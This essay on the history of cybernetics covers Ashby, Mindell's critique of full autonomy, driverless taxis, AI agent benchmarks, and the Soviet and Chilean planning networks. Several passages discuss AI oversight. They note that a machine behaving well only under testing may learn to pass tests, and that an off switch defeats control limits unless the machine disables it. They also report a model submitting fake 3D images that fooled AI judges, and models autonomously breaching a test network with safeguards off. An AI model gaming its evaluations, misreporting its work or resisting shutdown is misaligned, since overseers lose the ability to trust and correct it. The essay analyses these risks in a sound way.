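Ashby called the process "hunt and stick" in his textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The machine contains no description of its surroundings and no plan, though to someone who can't see the random numbers, it seems to search for what it wants and keep it once found. If someone rewires it in a way Ashby never thought of, it starts hunting again.

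This robustness makes the system slow to settle. Suppose each box had an even chance of settling on any try, and all of them had to settle on the same try. Four boxes would need 16 tries on average, but 20 boxes would need about a million. A brain that learned everything this way would never finish, and Ashby spent much of his later work on how large systems might adapt one part at a time.

Pickering thinks the homeostat embodies a whole philosophy. His working paper *Science of the Unknowable* argues that people have to deal with the unknown as it happens, because no store of information about the past will cover it. Wiener's predictor depended on the opposite assumption, that the statistics of past flights would also hold for the next one. Between flights 303 and 304, they didn't hold well enough for the predictor to work.

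The most adventurous follower of this philosophy was Stafford Beer, a management consultant who later worked for Allende's government in Chile. *The science of the unknowable* (Pickering, 2004) describes Beer's plans for an automatic factory that could adapt to its market. Living things already adapt, so Beer looked for one that might run the factory. He fed iron filings to water fleas in a tank and tried to influence them with magnets, until rust in the water spoiled the experiment. Pickering likes Beer's willingness to use a system he couldn't understand, provided it did something useful.

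### Eight disturbances, four responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulators, which are things that keep a quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

Suppose the sun can warm a greenhouse by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7. The gardener has four window settings, which cool the greenhouse by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, and she can see how strong the sun is before she chooses one. She therefore has 4 responses to 8 disturbances.

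| Warming by the sun | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, chosen for the fewest outcomes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Net change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooling, chosen for the least heat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Net change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

She can cancel four of the disturbances. For the fifth she has to reuse a window setting, and the same setting under a stronger sun makes the greenhouse warmer, which is a new outcome. Each outcome can cover at most four disturbances, so eight disturbances leave at least 8 ÷ 4 = 2 outcomes. With eight window settings she could reduce this to one outcome. Ashby summarized the principle as "only variety can destroy variety".

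The proof assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. When that isn't true, the regulator's job is easier. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts an allowance for passive protection, such as a blind that makes a sun of strength 6 feel like a sun of strength 5. The result of 2 is also only a minimum, and a gardener who can't see the sun in time will do worse. The law covers only the number of different outcomes, not how bad they are. In the table, the gardener who aims for the least heat gets five different outcomes instead of two, but her plants are better off.

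Anyone who wants to control something can read the law of requisite variety as a set of instructions. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* points out that a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target. A ruler who wants such control needs more inspectors, more files and faster computers, or subjects who differ less. A microworld of colored blocks is easy to control because its designer has removed most of the variety.

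Ashby also used the law to argue that people overestimate power, including a dictator's. He claimed that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was no more than one man's. He left this claim for future testing, but it looks much too strong, because a dictator has police and officials to watch and act for him. Ashby could answer that the officials then share the control.

An exercise in the book shows the limits better. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) His reports come through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the 10 million he would need to keep track of the enemy, so he has to rely on luck or on the enemy being predictable.

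The theorem itself supports neither reading. It compares the number of responses a regulator has with the number of disturbances it faces, and someone has to find out in each case which is larger. A thermostat usually has enough responses. A regulator for an economy presumably doesn't, though that may change if someone builds one with more responses.

### Weapons, hospitals and hobbies

Galison relies on wartime reports, correspondence and Wiener's publications, which show precisely what Wiener thought and when, but are weaker evidence about the many other people who took up his ideas. Pickering draws on devices, notebooks and careers, with much of the material coming from work that Ashby and others did as a hobby. His evidence proves that another kind of cybernetics existed, but not that it was gentle or would have been safer if it had spread.

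British psychiatry also involved domination. The contents page of *The Cybernetic Brain* lists a chapter on Grey Walter called "From Electroshock to the Psychedelic Sixties", and Ashby published research on patients' responses to convulsive therapy. Staff in 1940s mental hospitals had nearly total power over their patients. By contrast, a text by Hayles that Schultz (1999) posted to a mailing list describes Wiener as a man who designed killing machines but rejected lobotomy when many others endorsed it, and who refused military research after the war. The psychiatrists had ties to the war too. Walter recalled in *The Living Brain* (1953) that the idea of the tortoise went back to a wartime talk with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had come to him for help with data on the aiming errors of air gunners.

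A result from Ashby's later career also complicates Pickering's idea that one can cope without knowledge. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem whose title, as the Cybernetics Society gives it, is "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". "Model" has a limited meaning here. The theorem requires the best regulator's actions to correspond to the system's states, as the gardener's window settings correspond to the sun, but it doesn't require the regulator to contain a picture of the system. Pickering can therefore still use the homeostat as an example, but he can't easily claim Ashby as an opponent of representation, since Ashby put the word "model" in the title.

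Readers disagree sharply about Pickering's book. Goodwin, in *Is the Network a Brain?*, admired it and agreed that the British tradition was less militarist, but reports that Morozov, who used it for an article on Chile, called it "awful". Part of the difficulty is that Pickering uses the history to recommend a way forward. The review *Cybernetics in Action* quotes his hope that it "can make a difference in how we go on". This aim is legitimate, but it affects which projects he dwells on and how patiently he treats their failures.

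Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), a broad history of cybernetics in the United States, casts doubt on any single verdict. Engineers, physiologists and anthropologists took different things from Wiener, and even those who debated cybernetics at the Macy conferences never agreed on what it was. Some wanted a universal science, others a useful set of analogies. Cybernetics was also a fashion. In *Between Human and Machine*, a review of the book Mindell made from his thesis, Haigh (2003) compares its place in the 1950s to that of chaos theory in the 1980s. Cybernetics was more varied still outside the two countries that Galison and Pickering know best, and a 2023 collection edited by Hui has separate chapters on Britain and communist Poland.

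Cybernetics as a whole was not about domination or coping alone, and one person could hold both attitudes. Ashby wrote about generals and dictators as readily as about cats and mice. The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* explains that the name refers to a steersman guiding a frail ship through storms, an image that fits poorly with total control.

### A machine that surprises its makers

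Galison's history suggests that engineers will treat a surprising machine as an opponent, to be modelled from outside and beaten. Galison himself worries about what this does to people. In 2003, referring to the search for terrorists in travel and bank records, he warned that hunting for a hidden enemy turns everyone into data. Something similar could happen if governments tried to find dangerous AI systems by monitoring everyone who uses a computer.

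In Pickering's history, surprise is normal, and a sensible designer expects to adjust. The homeostat surprised Ashby only in a limited way: he couldn't predict which of its settings it would end up with. In a 1952 paper, listed at ashby.info, he asked whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer. He thought it could, if it had a source of random moves and a way to select the good ones. But Ashby had always decided beforehand what counted as success, so the surprises he welcomed were new ways to reach a goal he had chosen. In his textbook, he says that the goal comes from outside and that the book deals only with how to reach it.

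Trial and error also works only if the errors are survivable, as Ashby himself noticed. A thermostat responds only after the water has begun to cool, which does no harm. But a mouse that waited to feel the cat's claws would be dead, so it has to react to the cat's approach. Against a disaster that happens once, the homeostat's method is useless, and people need something more like Wiener's predictor, even if it predicts badly.

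Wiener distinguished between two devils. The Augustinian devil is confusion, such as a physicist faces when the laws of nature are hard to find but don't change to fool him. The Manichean devil bluffs and changes its tactics to win. Pickering's surprises are all Augustinian, because ponds and markets aren't trying to fool anyone. A machine that behaved well only while people were testing it would be Manichean, and adjusting it after each test might just teach it to pass tests.

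The law of requisite variety doesn't rule out human control of a machine with far more possible behaviors than people have responses, if the machine has an off switch. The law assumes that the same response leads to different outcomes depending on what the machine is doing, but an off switch stops the machine whatever it is doing. The law's proof applies again if the machine can keep the switch from working, which none of the machines in Galison's or Pickering's history could do.

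## What do histories of human–machine systems say about full autonomy?

Wiener and Ashby mostly worked with machines in a laboratory, with people beside them. The historian David Mindell has studied machines at work on warships, on the moon and on the sea floor. He knows the subject as an engineer too, and HuffPost's *David A. Mindell* credits him with more than thirty oceanographic expeditions and with engineering work on autonomous aircraft. In each case he studied, he finds that people stayed closely involved, though often in a different place and with a different job. He concludes that "full autonomy" describes no working machine well and is a poor goal for engineers. His history has held up well, but his forecast now looks doubtful.

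### Three myths

Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), the last of his three books on the subject, names three myths:

- **Linear progress** is the belief that machines develop in a fixed order, from those that carry people, to those that people operate from a distance, to those that need nobody.
- **Replacement** is the belief that machines take over human jobs one for one. According to Mindell, automation usually makes a task more complex, and often adds to the work or moves it to somebody else.
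- **Full autonomy** is the belief that robots can operate entirely on their own, now or in the future.

Mindell illustrates the first myth with the political scientist Peter Singer's claim in *Wired for War* that policymakers and the technology itself were both pushing humans out of the loop. In a talk transcribed at VoiceTube, Mindell answers that there is no evidence of this natural evolution, and good evidence that people are moving into "deeper intimacy with their machines". He would rather ask where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when.

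A historian can test the first two myths because they are about what has happened so far, but can test the third only in part because it is also about the future.

### Guns and a moon landing

Mindell's *Between Human and Machine* (2002) covers control engineering before Wiener, in naval gunnery, at Bell Laboratories and the Sperry Gyroscope Company, and in Vannevar Bush's laboratory at MIT. Sperry's anti-aircraft directors were mechanical computers that calculated where to aim. Where Sperry had no reliable mechanism for passing a number from one part to the next, it used a man. His job, which required no judgment about the enemy, was to watch two pointers, one driven by the machine, and turn a handwheel to keep the other lined up with it.

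Wartime engineers then replaced many of these men with electrical circuits. These were the guns that did so well against the V-1, in a contest that the Japanese review essay *制御技術の歴史* (2021) describes as two robots fighting. Crews still had to load the guns and repair the equipment, so Mindell is right that people remained. But machines replaced the men who matched pointers more or less one for one, which shows that machines can take over at least parts of jobs.

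The Apollo 11 landing in July 1969 is the best known of Mindell's cases. In the popular version, an alarm in the guidance computer nearly ended the mission, and Neil Armstrong switched off the automatic mode and relied on his own skill to land. Mindell starts with this story in *Digital Apollo* (2008) and argues that what happened was more complicated.

The alarms meant the computer had more jobs than it could finish, because a radar that the landing didn't need was taking up some of its time. The software restarted, dropped the less important jobs and kept guiding the spacecraft, as its programmers had intended. A few weeks earlier, controllers in Houston had wrongly called off a simulated landing over a similar alarm, and an engineer had then written a list of which alarms mattered. This time the controllers told the crew to continue.

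Armstrong took manual control because the automatic system was heading for a field of boulders. The computer still fired the thrusters in response to his hand controller and held the rate of descent he had chosen. The "manual" landing depended on Armstrong, the computer, flight controllers in Houston and programmers in Massachusetts.

In all six Apollo landings, the commander took control from the computer. This is better evidence that astronauts wanted control than that the landings required it. They were test pilots who had fought to be more than "spam in a can", and nobody knows how many of the landings would have succeeded if the computer had kept control. By early 1968, five of NASA's seven uncrewed Surveyor probes had landed on the moon automatically.

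### Undersea vehicles and the Predator

Mindell first came to the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole in 1988, he writes in an excerpt published by Scientific American (Mindell (2015), in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*). Woods Hole already had Alvin, a submarine for three people. Its engineers went on to build Jason, a robot on a cable, and later vehicles with no cable. Woods Hole kept using all three kinds, and in the 2010s engineers rebuilt Alvin instead of retiring it. If progress were linear, each new kind would have replaced the one before it.

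The reasons are practical. A cable carries live video, so scientists on the ship can argue about a rock while the robot stays beside it. A vehicle without a cable can survey a large area cheaply, but it has to communicate by sound, which carries very little data through water. Partly because of this limit, it works autonomously for hours, and people study its maps afterwards.

The Predator, an American military aircraft, was called "unmanned" because it had no pilot on board, but it depended on the work of many people. Crews in Nevada flew it over Afghanistan by satellite. The signal delay made landing from that distance risky, so a second crew near the runway handled takeoffs and landings. Around 2011, the US Air Force calculated that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including maintenance workers and the analysts who watched the video.

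### The work behind the demonstration

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who spent two decades at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, helps explain why people believe these myths. In the 1990s she and her colleagues studied a law firm where clerks entered the details of thousands of documents into a database. One of the lawyers thought that, ideally, chimpanzees could do this work. When the researchers watched the clerks, they found that it took judgment, for instance in deciding what a document was and where it began and ended. A manager who believed the lawyer would expect software to replace the clerks easily, and would find out later that their work had required judgment.

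Suchman describes a similar case from robotics in *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007). She visited Kismet, an MIT robot with a movable face that seemed in videos to hold a lively exchange with its designer, Cynthia Breazeal. Nobody in Suchman's party could get a sensible response out of it. Viewers of the videos tended to credit the robot with the whole performance, including the part that came from Breazeal's long practice.

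Her argument applies well to demonstrations and to any product whose maker prefers not to mention the staff who help run it. But it can't establish how much hidden work a given machine needs, and that amount can change quickly.

### Air France 447

If every machine is part of a system that includes people, accidents should often come from how designers divided the work between people and machines. Mindell's main example is Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Without a reliable speed reading, the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and the controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. The captain was on a rest break. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up and mostly kept it there until the wings stopped producing enough lift.

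A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died, less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The automation had flown the plane through the easy hours, then handed over control at the worst moment to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that height. They had to work out what had failed from conflicting instrument readings. Mindell sees the danger in arrangements like this, in which people trust a machine for so long that they can't take over from it.

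The crash also supports the opposite conclusion. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, and the plane would probably have flown on safely if nobody had touched the controls. An engineer could reasonably propose an autopilot that holds the plane level until the sensors recover. Airliners also became much safer in the decades when they became more automated. So the accident shows that a handover can be deadly, but not whether pilots should be more involved or less.

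Mindell also worries about responsibility. Machines called autonomous carry out choices that designers and managers made earlier, and a phrase like "the car decided" leaves those people out. Responsibility is also unclear when an officer approves a target that software has proposed. Mindell's argument works best for programs with written rules. When a neural network does something unexpected, it may be that nobody chose that behavior, though somebody chose to use the network.

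### Taxis without drivers

Mindell applied his history to cars in 2015, when Google was testing vehicles meant to need no driver. He told MIT News that his argument rested on "40 years' worth of examples" rather than first principles. He thought technology might reduce drivers' workload, but he did not see total automation as the logical endpoint. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century* reports that he considered the fully driverless car a rigid vision left over from the last century and expected people to stay in the loop.

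Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was carrying the public without drivers in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, as Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported. The best figures on the people behind the cars come from California, where companies have to report to a state commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives these:

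| Waymo in California | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Driverless rides in September | 1,528,823 |
| Rides, July to September | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven, July to September | 33.3 million |
| Times remote staff helped a car | 161,824 |
| Collisions, counting any contact | 201 |

Remote staff helped Waymo's cars about four times for every 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. The cars carried no passengers for nearly half of those miles. If they need help equally often with and without passengers, a typical ride of 4.25 miles has roughly a 2 percent chance of involving a remote worker. People also decide where the cars may go. Waymo kept them off freeways for more than two months in the middle of the year, and the commission had to approve its expansion to new areas.

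So Mindell's questions still have useful answers, but the people involved don't drive the cars. Somebody in an office can tell a stopped car how to get past a blocked lane, but the car has to brake on its own for a child who runs into the road. For ordinary trips in these cities, the full autonomy Mindell doubted now exists.

Replacement is going much more slowly in physical work generally. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings, and that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Mindell may therefore be right about many workplaces for a long time, because robots are expensive. But the same study found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell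 more in the jobs most exposed to robots, so it seems wrong to call replacement a myth in those jobs.

### Freelance projects and a network break-in

Software agents give a more direct test of replacement. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. An agent gets the same written brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one project in which the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone.

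In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent. Better models were only part of the reason. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, the agents were by then working with a second agent that played a demanding client, checked the files against the brief and sent poor work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times its rivals' limit.

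The index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with people, and every project starts with a brief that someone else wrote. Within those limits, it measures the one-for-one substitution that Mindell thought rare, and the July results show such substitution in about one project in six. That doesn't mean an agent can do a sixth of a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees.

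For now, people have to check the agents' work. When the researchers tried AI judges in July, the judges overestimated one AI model's success rate almost threefold. That AI model had submitted fake images of a 3D object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the object's shape. Mindell says automation creates this kind of work. Checking also recreates the problem of flight 447, because as the agents improve, the people who check them will find fewer faults and may well pay less attention.

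In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that is harder to fit into his account. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberate way in. A model started on a computer with access to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain the credentials of an administrator in the research department. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An older OpenAI model failed every time. In April, AISI had reported that the best result on a smaller network with weaker defenses was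 3 successes in 10 attempts, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. During their runs, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. One important Windows defense was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

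The test's main limitation is that nobody was defending the network. In a real company, a person might notice the intruder and cut the connection, so the test is weak evidence of how such a contest would end. But it does show that a model can pursue a goal through many hours of unfamiliar problems without anyone directing it. Mindell could still point to the people who built the network, chose the goal and started the run. But their part was over once the run began, and they hadn't planned the routes that the models found.

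### The record and the forecast

Mindell argues that engineers kept promising fully autonomous vehicles and kept delivering systems with people in them. His cases support this, although he chose expensive machines in extreme places, where an organization can afford a large staff and will go to great lengths to avoid losing the vehicle. Automation did remove the operator from a more ordinary machine, the elevator. But when the economist James Bessen examined about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found that elevator operator was the only one that had since disappeared mainly because of automation. This suggests that Mindell is right about whole occupations, though there are exceptions.

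The forecast also assumes that future machines will fail for the same reasons as past ones. In most of his cases, people stayed involved because engineers couldn't write down in advance what to do in every situation. That was a very good reason when machines followed written rules, but it is weaker for systems that learn from examples and can try something else when a first attempt fails. We need tests like AISI's to measure how much weaker it is.

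Overcoming Bias' *Missing Engagement* quotes a passage saying that in spaceflight, undersea exploration and aviation, the most advanced products still have "a driver or pilot somewhere in the network". Counting anyone who sets a goal or answers an occasional question would save the forecast that people will stay involved, but it would also make the forecast true of almost any machine, including one that does great damage before anybody looks at it. The danger depends more on whether someone can see what the machine is doing in time to stop it.

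Mindell also thinks people should stay involved, whether or not the forecast is right. In his cases nobody had to insist on it, because the machines worked badly or not at all without people. Where machines work well enough alone, people will stay only if a law or a cautious company requires it, and somebody will have to pay them to watch.

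## What do the Soviet and Chilean projects show about planning by computer?

Mindell's engineers wanted computers to steer vehicles, while engineers in the Soviet Union and Chile wanted them to help manage whole economies. The Soviet and Chilean engineers worked for socialist governments with no stake in American air defense, so their projects are a useful check on historians like Edwards, whose cases all come from the United States. Slava Gerovitch and Benjamin Peters wrote the main histories of the Soviet efforts, and Eden Medina wrote the main history of the Chilean one. Neither country got an economy run by computer, and ministers, managers and soldiers had as much to do with that as the machines did.

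### From "pseudo-science" to party program

In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet Literary Gazette, ridiculed the American enthusiasm for thinking machines. He had seen an issue of Time magazine with a computer on the cover, but he hadn't read Wiener. Other journalists and philosophers took his article as a signal from above, repeated his criticisms and added their own. They accused cybernetics of two opposite philosophical errors and called it both a pseudo-science and a dangerous weapon. Gerovitch tells this story in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015).

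The Soviet military was meanwhile building computers in secret. Two programs began competing in January 1950, and the winner was a room-sized machine called Strela. Seven copies went into military service, where their uses included helping to design the hydrogen bomb. The engineers had to choose their terms carefully, so they called a computer's memory "storage" and information theory "the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise".

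In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, three leading figures in military computing defended cybernetics in the journal that had attacked it. They argued only that it worked, and did not try to reconcile it with official philosophy. By 1961 the Communist Party's program listed cybernetics among the sciences that would build communism, and the newspapers were calling computers "machines of communism".

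Gerovitch, in *From newspeak to cyberspeak*, argues that Soviet cybernetics was a movement for radical reform in science and society. Under Stalin, ideologues could overrule a geneticist or an economist by quoting doctrine. Geneticists later protected their subject by renaming it "biological cybernetics", mathematical economists renamed theirs "economic cybernetics", and both claimed the objectivity of the computer. But by the 1970s officials were using the same language to defend the hierarchies that the reformers had hoped to change.

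### A plan for two industries

Aksel Berg, the admiral who chaired the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, promised in 1962 that computers would solve the problem of "continuous optimal planning". An economy with only two industries shows what they would have had to compute. The industries are coal and electricity, and each uses some of both products.

| | To make 1 unit of coal | To make 1 unit of electricity |
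|---|---|---|
| Coal needed | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Electricity needed | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each column lists the inputs an industry needs to make one unit of its product, and each row shows where a product goes. In the first row, the coal industry burns 0.2 units of coal for every unit it produces, and the power stations burn 0.3 units for every unit of electricity.

The planners want 50 units of coal and 20 of electricity left over for everybody else, which economists call final demand. Producing just 50 and 20 won't do, because that alone would use up 16 units of coal and 22 of electricity. Producing those extra amounts takes another 9.8 and 8.6, and so on in ever smaller rounds. A clerk could work through a few rounds on paper. A computer can solve the whole problem at once by writing it as

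x = Ax + d

where x is the list of outputs, A is the table above and d is final demand. The answer is 85 units of coal and 60 of electricity:

- Coal: 0.2 × 85 + 0.3 × 60 + 50 = 17 + 18 + 50 = 85
- Electricity: 0.4 × 85 + 0.1 × 60 + 20 = 34 + 6 + 20 = 60

A table for a thousand products has a million entries. Many would be zero, but somebody has to find out the rest and keep them current. The managers know these figures, but they have reasons to lie. For example, coal managers who want some slack might report needing 0.5 units of electricity per unit of coal instead of 0.4. The computer would then set targets of about 89.5 units of coal and 71.9 of electricity. The false figure would raise the electricity target by a fifth, and nothing in the calculation would reveal it.

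Like the General Problem Solver, the equation takes its goal as given, and whether households should get more coal or more electricity is a political question. Most of the Soviet planners' troubles were not mathematical, though the Cowles economists had treated planning as a mathematical problem.

### Glushkov's network

By 1960, three million officials were trying to keep track of the Soviet economy, according to *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017). One forecast was that within 20 years, the planned growth would require a bureaucracy as large as the entire working population.

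Anatoly Kitov, who worked in military computing, was the first to propose a computer network as the remedy. In 1959 he suggested that civilian planners share the armed forces' equipment. The Party welcomed his first letter, but a second one ruined his military career because he had bypassed his superiors. Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Ukraine, took up the idea in 1962. His All-State Automated System, or OGAS, was to link some 20,000 computers at factories and other sites to hundreds of regional centers and a hub in Moscow. Glushkov expected it to take 30 years, 300,000 operators and 20 billion rubles. He also wanted electronic receipts to replace cash.

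The design of OGAS was looser than the pure closed world it sounds like. In *Questions for Ben Peters*, an interview with Gershon, Peters says that nearly all the Soviet network proposals from 1959 to 1989 were "decentralized pyramids". Moscow was at the top, but any two authorized users could contact each other directly.

CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* recounts that Glushkov went to the Kremlin on the morning of 1 October 1970 to ask the Politburo for the money. General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev and Premier Aleksei Kosygin, whose support he was counting on, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through a counterproposal that allowed key production centers to have computers but not to connect them. Glushkov, who died in 1982, kept trying for years and came to suspect American sabotage.

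Peters blames the Soviet ministries. In a passage printed in e-flux's *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters writes that "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". The Soviet state looked like a single hierarchy on paper, but its ministries behaved like rival firms, and a shared network threatened each one's control over its own information. The United States built ARPANET with generous state funding and cooperative research groups.

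There is good evidence for the rivalry. When economists asked the Ministry of Defense in the mid-1960s to open its network to civilian use, the ministry replied that it already got all the money it asked for, and that cooperating would leave both sides with nothing. In the 1970s the industrial ministries bought computers, but each built a system incompatible with the others. Lower-level managers had their own reasons to resist. A CIA report on Soviet computerized management noted that tight integration "leaves little room for error or obfuscation", which would have been a problem for the coal managers with their extra tenth of a unit.

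Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, thinks Peters treats this rivalry too much as an accident. Graham (2017), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, argues that people in a socialist system fight over prestige and influence as others fight over money, and that a planned economy can't survive such fights because it depends on everyone cooperating. If he is right, OGAS would have failed even with Brezhnev at the meeting.

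Yee (2017), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, makes the more practical objection that Peters says almost nothing about Soviet computers or telephone lines, although the United States had enough of both to let graduate students play with them. Yee adds that OGAS was a reform of the whole economy, while ARPANET began with no such purpose. Peters (2016) had already answered the point about equipment in a conference abstract, *The Soviet Internet*, which says that working military networks disprove technological backwardness as the explanation.

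A few military networks show that Soviet engineers knew how to connect computers, but not that the country could equip 20,000 sites. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a census of January 1970 that found 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, against 62,500 in the United States. Glushkov's plan called for nearly four times as many computers as the whole country had. The Moscow institute in charge of the plan's economic side received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a high school. The ministries were the reason nobody connected the machines, but even with a friendlier Politburo, the network would have been much smaller than Glushkov planned, at least for many years.

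Gerovitch sees the harm in how the ministries used their computers. Managers needed more than 60 signatures to approve the production of an ordinary flat iron, and the new systems generated still more paper. The Nautilus article reports about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s and 800 billion by the mid-1980s. It doesn't explain how anyone counted them, and a two-hundredfold increase looks too large for both figures to measure the same thing, though an increase is believable. Officials made their figures look better before passing them up, so the leadership understood less of what was going on even as it received more data.

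### Cybersyn

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, who later designed the Coordinator with Winograd, was a senior manager at Chile's state development agency. Salvador Allende's government was nationalizing firms faster than it could find people to run them. Flores wrote to Stafford Beer, whose books on management he admired, and Beer came to Santiago that November. Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* covers Project Cybersyn, the system they built, until the coup of September 1973.

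Chile had only about 50 computers, and the project could use just one large one. Beer therefore designed a system that needed very little computing. Its telex machines, which send typed messages over a line, connected the factories to Santiago. A program called Cyberstride checked the factories' figures for signs of trouble. Officials were meant to try out policies on an economic simulator, CHECO, and discuss the results in an operations room.

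A factory reported a few numbers, such as its output, its stock of raw materials and the share of workers absent. Cyberstride compared each number with recent ones and estimated whether a change was chance or the start of a trend. If the change looked serious, the warning went first to the factory's managers, who had a set time to fix the problem. The warning went to the next level up only if they failed.

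Beer applied the law of requisite variety to Cybersyn's design. Officials in Santiago could never have had enough responses for everything that might go wrong in hundreds of factories, so he left most problems to people in the factories. Glushkov's network was supposed to help calculate what every factory should make, whereas Cybersyn mostly monitored factories for signs of trouble. But a factory kept its freedom only as long as its numbers stayed in range, and somebody else could set the range and the deadline for fixing a problem. These safeguards were rules about who got a message first, and a less friendly government could have changed them without touching the equipment.

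After a newspaper reported in January 1973 that a computer was running Chile, Beer had to defend himself against British critics who charged that he was building a tool for central control. Medina finds the practice disappointing because the engineers who modelled the factories talked mainly to managers, even though Beer and Allende both wanted workers to take part.

The operations room is the best-known part of the Chilean project, though the government never ran the economy from it. It was a hexagon with seven white swivel chairs, and an official could call up charts on the wall by pressing buttons in an armrest. Beer left out keyboards because he assumed that the men in the chairs couldn't type and wouldn't want a secretary in the way. Medina takes this as a sign of who was expected to be in charge in the revolution. The screens looked computerized, but graphic designers drew the charts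 by hand and photographed them as slides.

Cybersyn's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against Allende and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Flores set up a command center in the presidential palace and used the telex network to find out which trucks were available, which roads were open and what supplies factories were running out of. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. The government kept essential goods moving and survived the strike.

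It is hard to say how much Cybersyn helped the government withstand the strike, which ended in November after a political bargain in which Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The forecasting program and the operations room played little part. The telex network helped more, because it let people in different places write to each other quickly and keep a record. Any government with several hundred telex machines could have done the same, but Flores deserves credit for thinking of connecting them before he needed them.

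Medina interviewed many of the participants, and her account is excellent on what they hoped for and how they argued. It can't show whether Cybersyn improved production, because the project didn't last long enough. Peters told Gershon that designers in all three countries liked to compare their networks to a brain or nervous system, but that these comparisons differ less from each other than from the work of building a network. His caution applies to Chile too, where Beer had a theory of the nervous system but his colleagues were working with telex operators in October 1972.

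Many people on the left still find Cybersyn inspiring. Reynolds describes it as an attempt to "rationalise and democratise" planning, but the two aims were in tension more than that phrase suggests. The army ended the experiment when it overthrew Allende's government on 11 September 1973. Allende died that day, and Flores spent the next three years in prison.

### Machines as "tools to think with"

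When Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general, asked the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986 to set up a council on artificial intelligence, he told it that artificial intelligence in the literal sense didn't exist and never would. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, explains that the request and the claim were consistent because Soviet researchers had mostly come to regard computers as "tools to think with" that could help people reason but had no intelligence of their own.

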